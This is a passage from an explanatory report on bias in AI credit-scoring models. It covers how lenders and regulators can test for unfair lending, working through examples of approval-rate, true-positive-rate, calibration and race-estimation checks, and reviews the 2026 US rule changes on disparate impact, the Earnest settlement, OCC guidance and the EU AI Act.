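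Liu and colleagues proved that requiring equal approval rates or equal true positive rates across groups can raise a group's average score, leave it unchanged or lower it. In some situations, equal approval rates lower the average but equal true positive rates do not. Under a mild assumption, a lender that seeks only profit never lowers the average, because it stops lending before it reaches people whom a loan would be expected to harm. Simulations with American credit scores from 2003 agreed with the theory.

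Fairness rules have better results if the lender underestimates how likely the group is to repay. If the 50 people it rates at 50% actually have a 70% chance of repaying, approving everyone would raise the average score by 11 points instead of lowering it by 4. So whether a rule that increases lending helps depends on whether the group's low scores are accurate, which is hardest to know when borrowers have little credit history.

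The model covers only one round of lending. It also assumes the score contains everything relevant about an applicant, so it leaves out the benefit of a longer credit file.

#### When a fairer policy also pays the lender

In the table above, the lender gives up profit whenever it lends to more of the group. Valdrighi, Valera and Raimundo (2026), in *The Delayed Societal Cost of Unfairness*, asked whether this is still true once borrowers return with changed scores. They adapted the model of Liu and colleagues, compared policies that gave different weights to fairness, and judged each policy on the population its own decisions had produced.

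The main result concerns applicants at the lender's break-even point, whose loans earn nothing on average. Approving a few more of them therefore costs the lender almost nothing today, and the lender gains later if the loans leave them better customers than rejection would. In that case, lenders that give fairness little or no weight would do better by giving it more, and the disadvantaged group would be at least as well off.

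This holds for policies that help the worse-off group without rejecting more people from the better-off group. If a policy equalises the groups partly by lending less to the better-off group, the gain from the worse-off group must outweigh the loss from the better-off one. In tests on FICO credit scores, policies with a small weight on fairness were worse on both counts when the lender counted only profits and losses on loans it had made.

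Valdrighi and colleagues also found that the share of a lender's decisions that are correct can rise because the group's credit has got worse, which makes rejections easier to justify. A lender that sees accuracy rise after retraining a model could mistake this for progress.

Their lender does not retrain its model, so the result is not evidence of self-correction. They cite Jin and co-authors (2026), who use repeated retraining to reduce unfairness, but the lender in that work deliberately includes fairness in the model's objective. Ordinary retraining on repayment data has no fairness objective.

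#### What happens to real credit scores

American credit records show little sign that the gap between White and Black people's average scores closes with age. Bakker and colleagues found that it was 97 points at age 30 and 92 at age 60. Scores did become more informative with age. The error in the first comparison, between people with the same score, was largest for people in their twenties, perhaps because their files contained less information.

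Blattner and Nelson describe how a gap could sustain itself. People with thin files get fewer loans, so their files stay thin and lenders keep rejecting them. Bakker and colleagues suggest that some people may instead have thin files because early missed payments cut them off from credit. By age 25, 69% of Black people and 31% of White people had a payment at least 90 days late on their record, mostly on credit cards, student loans and household bills.

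If early missed payments are a large part of the problem, more first loans would not be enough to solve it, because some of them would damage the credit files they were meant to build. More than ten years of income data explained only 30% of the racial gap in repayment. Where people grew up had a lasting effect. People who spent more of their childhood in counties where others repaid their debts were more likely to repay their own, even at the same adult income.

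## How a lender or regulator can check and correct a model

A lender whose model wrongly rejects reliable immigrants may never notice the lost profit, and Rosa cannot know that a better model would have approved her. So if retraining doesn't remove the bias, someone has to look for it. Lenders and regulators can compare approval rates, true positive rates, calibration and the results of marginal loans across groups. They can also search for an equally accurate model with smaller gaps between them.

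### Comparing approval rates

A gap in approval rates between groups appears when a model copies officers' prejudice, relies on thin credit files or has stopped lending to a group it underrates. A lender needs only its decisions and each applicant's group to measure the gap, so it doesn't have to wait for loans to mature. But a gap also appears when groups differ in risk, so it justifies an investigation but doesn't prove a fault. A gap of zero is also weak evidence that a model has no fault, as simulations by Kilbertus and colleagues showed.

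A gap can also look small or large depending on whether the lender compares approval rates or rejection rates. Suppose a lender approves 98% of native-born applicants and 94% of immigrants. The immigrants' approval rate is about 96% of the native-born rate, but their rejection rate is three times as high, at 6% compared with 2%.

### Comparing true positive rates

The true positive rate gap compares approval rates among reliable applicants only, so it can reveal the harm from thin files, which the other checks on repayment miss. But a lender does not know which rejected applicants were reliable. If it counts only its own borrowers, it finds that it approved 100% of the reliable people in every group, because it approved everyone it counted. In the thin-file example, the real rates were 77% and 39%.

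A lender can fill in the missing outcomes through exploration, or by using credit bureau records to see how rejected applicants handled other debts. It also needs enough cases to measure the gap in approval rates between reliable applicants in each group. Suppose it learns the outcomes of 400 reliable applicants in each group and had approved about half of them. The margin of error on the gap is about 7 percentage points. If the lender retrains its model and measures the gap again with new applicants, the margin of error on the change is about 10 points, so it couldn't tell whether retraining had removed a 5-point gap or left it unchanged. With 10,000 reliable applicants in each group, the margin on the change falls to about 2 points. Running the old and new models on the same applicants, as Freddie Mac did, also gives a more precise comparison.

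Label bias can distort this check too. If collectors hide more of one group's missed payments, the lender will count some unreliable people in that group as reliable.

### Comparing calibration

If a model predicts a 10% default rate for a group of immigrant borrowers and only 6% default, it is overestimating their risk. A lender or regulator can catch such errors with a calibration check, which compares predicted and actual default rates. The check works only for groups that still receive some loans, and a biased default record can make a fair model look wrong.

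A lender can also pass the check by ignoring information it has about applicants. Suppose that in a group of 100 applicants, half have a 90% chance of repaying and half have a 50% chance. If the lender ignores their individual files and predicts the average, 70%, for everyone, its predictions are calibrated. But with a cut-off of 75%, it rejects all 100, including 45 people from the safer half who would have repaid.

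### Comparing marginal borrowers

Becker's outcome test is easier to apply to a model than to a loan officer, because the model's scores show which borrowers were close to the cut-off. If 25% of native-born borrowers just above the cut-off default and only 15% of immigrants do, the lender is holding immigrants to a higher standard.

But few borrowers fall in this narrow range. With 200 from each group and a default rate of about 25%, the margin of error on the difference in default rates is 8.5 percentage points, so the lender could easily miss a smaller bias. The result covers only applicants near the cut-off. It also depends on the outcome the lender chooses to measure, as it did at the British high-cost lender.

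### Searching for an equally accurate model with smaller gaps

Two models can be equally accurate and still make different mistakes. In the invented example below, 80 of 100 native-born applicants and 80 of 100 immigrants would repay.

| | Model 1 | Model 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Loans made | 120 | 120 |
| Loans repaid | 108 | 108 |
| Reliable native-born applicants approved | 68 of 80 (85%) | 59 of 80 (74%) |
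| Reliable immigrants approved | 40 of 80 (50%) | 49 of 80 (61%) |

Both models make the same number of good loans, but the true positive rate gap is 35 points with the first and about 13 with the second. Lawyers call the second a less discriminatory alternative. Switching to it gives loans to nine more reliable immigrants and nine fewer reliable native-born applicants. An alternative that adds useful information, such as rent records, can help one group without denying loans to reliable applicants in the other.

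To find an alternative, a lender trains many versions of its model. It can drop some inputs, change the settings or penalise gaps between groups during training, then choose the version with the smallest gap among those that are accurate enough. These versions could include the adjustments Alcarva tested at the European lender. The lender uses applicants' groups to compare the versions, but does not need them to score applicants with the chosen one.

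A search like this can appear to succeed by chance. Suppose 100 models all have a true gap of 10 points, and the standard error of each measurement is 2 points. If the errors are independent, the smallest measured gap will be about 5 points. The lender therefore has to measure the selected model's gap again on applicants it did not use in the search.

A more serious problem is that the lender judges accuracy by its own records, and in simulations by Chien and colleagues such records favoured the faulty model. A lender that accepted only equally accurate replacements could therefore have kept that model. If the default records are biased, a search for alternatives will favour models that predict those records well.

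### Testing for racial bias without asking about race

All these checks require the lender to know which group each applicant belongs to. US mortgage lenders have to collect applicants' race, which helps explain why so much of the research concerns mortgages. For most other loans, Regulation B, which implements the Equal Credit Opportunity Act (ECOA), generally forbids lenders from asking. This makes it harder for a loan officer to discriminate by race, but also for the lender to find out whether its model does.

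There are exceptions, including one for lenders that test themselves for discrimination. In 2010 Congress also required lenders to collect data on small-business applications. Covered lenders have until 1 January 2028 to comply with the rule the CFPB issued in May 2026. According to the CFPB's summary, the rule still covers race and ethnicity but no longer covers prices or reasons for denial. The data could therefore show whether lenders reject minority-owned firms more often, but not whether they charge them more.

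Other lenders estimate race from names and addresses. A common method starts with the racial make-up of people who share the applicant's surname, then adjusts it for where the applicant lives. Suppose 40% of people with a certain surname are Black and 60% are White. The applicant's neighbourhood is home to three in every 100,000 Black Americans and one in every 100,000 White Americans. The chance that the applicant is Black is then

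0.4 × 3 / (0.4 × 3 + 0.6 × 1) = 67%

The lender can assign the applicant to the likelier group, or count the applicant as 67% Black and 33% White.

Mistakes in these estimates can make a gap look smaller. Suppose a lender approves 80% of White applicants and 60% of Black applicants, a gap of 20 points. Of the people it classes as Black, 84% really are, as in the study of pandemic loans. Of those it classes as White, 90% are. If the mistakes are unrelated to approval, the measured rates are

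Classed as Black: 0.84 × 60% + 0.16 × 80% = 63.2%

Classed as White: 0.90 × 80% + 0.10 × 60% = 78.0%

The measured gap is about 15 points.

Mistakes in estimating race can also make an approval gap look larger. Suppose a lender approves 80% of its 900 White applicants, who all live in mostly White neighbourhoods. It also has 100 Black applicants, and approves 50% of the 50 who live in mostly Black neighbourhoods and 70% of the other 50, who are better off and live in mostly White ones. Its overall approval rate for Black applicants is 60%, so the true gap is 20 points. If the lender guesses race from neighbourhood, it counts the better-off Black applicants as White. It then measures approval rates of 50% for Black applicants and 79.5% for White applicants, a gap of almost 30 points. A lender that also makes mortgages can check its estimates against the race that mortgage applicants reported,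 but its other customers may differ from them.

Some traits are even harder to estimate. Rosa's surname may suggest that she is Hispanic, but not whether she was born abroad. Lenders also face legal uncertainty, and in comments on the CFPB's new rule, some asked whether they may lawfully use such estimates to check their own compliance.

### Limits on using protected traits to correct a model

A lender may use race or sex to test a model, but using either to score applicants is disparate treatment, even if the aim is to reduce a gap between groups.

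Smith School of Business' *AI Bias* argues that forbidding lenders to use gender data in machine learning can hurt women, whom the ban is meant to protect. Suppose 20 women and 80 men apply with identical files, and 80% of the women but only 72% of the men would repay. A model that ignores sex predicts a 73.6% chance of repayment for each applicant, so a lender with a cut-off of 75% rejects everyone, including 16 women who would have repaid. If the model uses sex, the lender approves all the women. But the lender also rejects every man because of his sex, although most of the men would have repaid, and the ban is meant to prevent that kind of treatment.

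Until recently, American lenders could also use a special purpose credit programme. A for-profit lender could write a plan to serve a class of people who would probably not get credit under its usual standards, or would get it on worse terms. The plan could require participants to share a trait such as race or national origin. Besides helping those borrowers, such a programme could have supplied the missing repayment records for a group the lender's model underrated. The CFPB's 2026 rule forbids lenders to use race, colour, national origin or sex in this way. A programme for anyone with a thin credit file would not depend on those traits and could still reach Rosa.

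### Whether officers can catch a model's mistakes

Many lenders have a model recommend a decision and let an officer make the final one. In *The Power of Disagreement*, a field experiment on loan evaluations, officers made more accurate and fairer decisions when they were encouraged to assess the model's recommendations critically than when they accepted them automatically, according to ASU News' *Keeping tabs on the algorithm* (2026). In some cases, disagreeing with the model led to better results for both lenders and borrowers. Tian Lu worked on both this experiment and the study of the Asian microlender.

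The experiment supports asking officers to think before they agree with a model's recommendation. This does not mean they should overrule the model more often, because an officer can examine a recommendation carefully and still accept it.

In *1 + 1 > 2?*, Lu and Zhang ran a field experiment with a large Asian microloan company, varying how much information loan officers had and whether they saw an explanation of the machine's predictions. Officers did significantly better when they had both a large amount of information and an explanation, which is easier to challenge when they have other facts to compare it with. The combination led them to reconsider their judgments, reduced gender bias and helped them notice patterns in the data that they had overlooked.

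In *The Value of Man in AI + Man*, Chen, Cheng and colleagues (2026) studied when loan officers add value to a model's recommendations at a company that lends to small businesses. Officers contributed more to profit when they collected and used "soft" information, facts that are hard to record as numbers. They contributed less when their interests conflicted with the lender's, when they distrusted algorithms and when they were mentally tired. An officer who phones Rosa and learns that a client paid her late has a good reason to overrule the model, unlike one who does so out of tiredness or distrust of algorithms. The study measured profit, so it does not show whether the officers' decisions were fair to different groups.

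A biased officer can also undo a correction to the model, such as the removal of a trait, by adjusting its predictions. *On the Fairness of Machine-Assisted Human Decisions* (Gillis, McLaughlin and Spiess, 2021) examines how the properties of a prediction affect the choices of the person who uses it. Suppose a model that ignores national origin correctly gives Rosa a 20% risk of default. Her officer wrongly believes that immigrants are 10 points riskier, so he raises the figure to 30% and rejects her. If the model had used national origin and he knew it, he would have less reason to adjust its prediction.

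Lenders therefore have to check overrides as well as scores. If the model recommends approving 1,000 native-born applicants and 1,000 immigrants, and officers reject 50 of the first group and 120 of the second, the lender has a problem that testing the model will not reveal. Overrides also change the data used for the next round of training. If officers mainly use them to reject applicants, the lender collects less repayment data for training the model.

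### US law on disparate impact

A model's bias may persist without anyone intending it, so disparate impact law largely determines whether anyone can challenge the bias. The CFPB (2025) proposed in November 2025 to remove disparate impact from Regulation B. It received about 64,500 comments, most of them opposed, according to its *Equal Credit Opportunity Act (Regulation B)* (2026). The agency adopted the rule as proposed, and it took effect on 21 July 2026.

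The CFPB's main argument rests on the text of ECOA, which forbids discrimination "on the basis of" race and other traits. The Supreme Court has allowed disparate-impact claims under laws whose text refers to the consequences of an action and not only to the intent behind it. The CFPB finds no such language in ECOA, and notes that the earlier regulation relied on the act's history instead of its text. It also fears that the threat of liability leads lenders to consider protected traits when they design policies, and discourages innovations whose effects on each group are uncertain.

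Opponents reply that ECOA's wording does cover effects, and that Congress intended it to. A 1976 Senate report said courts and agencies were free to look at "the effects of a creditor's practices". NCLC's *CFPB Guts Core Equal Credit Opportunity Act Protections* calls the change a break with 50 years of consistent authority. Many opponents also told the CFPB that disparate-impact liability matters more as lenders adopt AI.

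One industry commenter argued that lenders already have every incentive to find reliable borrowers and to drop rules that exclude them for no good reason. This is true of mistakes whose losses lenders can see, but much less convincing for a group the lender has stopped serving, because the lender can't see the profit it is missing. Supporters of the rule also say that the ban on disparate treatment still covers a lender that deliberately uses a stand-in for race. But a model can learn to use postcodes as a stand-in for race without anyone intending it.

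Disparate-impact liability gives lenders a reason to look for bias, but they still need a check that can find it. Courts accept creditworthiness as a justification, so a lender could defend a model that accurately predicts defaults even if collectors' decisions had biased the default records. Liability could also push a lender to close an approval gap by lending to people who are likely to default, which would harm some of them.

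Despite the new rule, disparate-impact claims remain possible for home loans under the Fair Housing Act, and under some state laws, as Consumer Finance Monitor's *CFPB's Final Rule Recalibrates Fair Lending Enforcement* (2026) points out. The rule is likely to have its largest effects on credit cards, car finance, personal loans and some business loans, including the loan Rosa wants for her van. Greenberg Traurig's *CFPB Final Rule Revises ECOA Framework, Narrows Disparate Impact and Discouragement Standards* (2026) notes that courts may also reject the CFPB's reading of ECOA.

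Federal regulators have stopped looking for this kind of bias. The CFPB told Congress in spring 2026 that it no longer used disparate impact in supervision or enforcement and was seeking direct evidence of intentional discrimination, according to Venable's *CFPB Makes Significant Changes to Regulation B* (2026). FindKnowDo's *OCC Drops "Disparate Impact" Oversight* reports a similar change at the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), which supervises national banks. A model that has learned a bias from old records is unlikely to leave evidence of intent.

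### The Massachusetts settlement with Earnest

State law can still apply to such a model. On 10 July 2025, the Massachusetts Attorney General's Office announced a $2.5 million settlement with Earnest Operations, a student loan company (*AG Campbell Announces $2.5 Million Settlement With Student Loan Lender*, 2025). The office alleged that Earnest had failed to reduce the risk that its AI underwriting models would harm non-White and non-citizen applicants. Earnest had used such models since 2014, in a three-stage process that included "knockout rules" (ABA Banking Journal, *Mass. AG reaches settlement with student loan firm for $2.5M*, 2025).

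A knockout rule rejects an applicant because of one fact alone. If a lender automatically rejected everyone without permanent residence, for example, retraining the model would not help those applicants, because the model would never score them and the lender would never see whether they repaid. An auditor who tested only the model would miss the rule, so a check has to cover every step from application to decision.

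National Law Review's *Massachusetts AG Settles Student Loan Lender AI-Based Fair Lending Violations* reports that the state also accused Earnest of failing to properly oversee its models and its process for overriding them, and of failing to assess the models for discriminatory effects. DLA Piper's *State action targets use of biased AI underwriting models* (2025) explains that the settlement requires Earnest to develop and maintain a detailed governance structure. Because the case settled, no court decided whether the allegations were true. The settlement does show that a state can demand checks that federal regulators no longer seek.

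### The OCC's guidance on AI

The OCC treats ordinary scoring models separately from generative AI. In April 2026 it issued new advice with the Federal Reserve and the FDIC on how banks should develop, validate and monitor models. The OCC's *Model Risk Management* (2026) states that the advice is not enforceable and that examiners will not criticise a bank for failing to follow it. The bulletin also withdrew the OCC's 1997 guidance on examining credit scoring models, including an appendix on compliance.

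On 4 November the OCC published *Super Intelligence* (OCC 2026), a framework for bank examiners. "Super intelligence" is the US government's new term for what it previously called artificial intelligence. The framework lists credit decisions among the uses it covers, but according to a footnote it applies mainly to generative AI and AI agents. It would therefore be more relevant than the April advice if a bank asked a large language model to judge Rosa's application, and less relevant if the bank used a conventional default model.

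Morrison Foerster's *OCC Issues Supervisory Framework for Bank Use of Super Intelligence* (2026) confirms that the framework sets no enforceable standards. It suggests that banks consider whether their data are representative, and warns that complex systems can make it harder to explain an outcome or detect a legal violation. An examiner could use these points to ask about bias, but a bank that never compared how its model treats different groups would not break any rule in the framework.

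Better Markets, a group that campaigns for stricter financial regulation, criticised the framework on 23 November. According to NJTODAY.NEWS's *Watchdog says OCC's AI guidance for banks fails to protect loan applicants* (2026), the group said that the framework ignores the risk of AI rejecting creditworthy applicants without a clear reason, and leaves banks to decide how AI affects fair lending. The group also said that the framework does not hold boards and senior managers ultimately responsible, and is inconsistent about whether AI is a separate category of risk.

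The text partly supports the charge of inconsistency. Examiners are told not to treat AI as a separate risk, and banks need not decide separately how much AI risk to accept, yet the governance section suggests that boards may do so. The complaint about explanations needs qualifying, because Regulation B already requires lenders to notify applicants of a rejection, and the framework does not change banks' legal duties.

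Better explanations would not expose most of the biases a model can keep, either. A lender could truthfully tell Rosa that it rejected her because of her short credit history. Only a comparison of many applicants would show that this reason excludes a larger share of reliable immigrants than of reliable native-born applicants. Independent audits of lending models, Better Markets' other proposal, would be more useful if auditors could find out which groups applicants belong to and how often people the lender would normally reject repay their loans.

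### The EU AI Act

European law goes further in requiring lenders to look for bias. The EU AI Act classes systems that assess people's creditworthiness as high-risk, except those that detect financial fraud. In 2026, EU lawmakers agreed to postpone the start of the duties for these high-risk systems from 2 August 2026 to 2 December 2027.

Developers of high-risk systems will have to examine their training data for biases that could lead to discrimination, and take steps to prevent or reduce them. If a system keeps learning after its release, the act also requires developers to reduce the risk that biased outputs will feed into later inputs, as happens when a lender retrains a model only on the borrowers it selected. People must be able to oversee the system and override it, and lenders will have to assess its effects on fundamental rights before they use it.

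The act also eases the problem of missing data on race by allowing developers to process sensitive data such as ethnicity when this is strictly necessary to detect and correct bias, subject to safeguards. A lender that has never recorded applicants' ethnicity would still have to collect or estimate it. The act does not set a maximum gap between groups. It also does not require lenders to approve some of the applicants they would normally reject, so a lender could examine its data carefully and still not know whether Rosa would have repaid.
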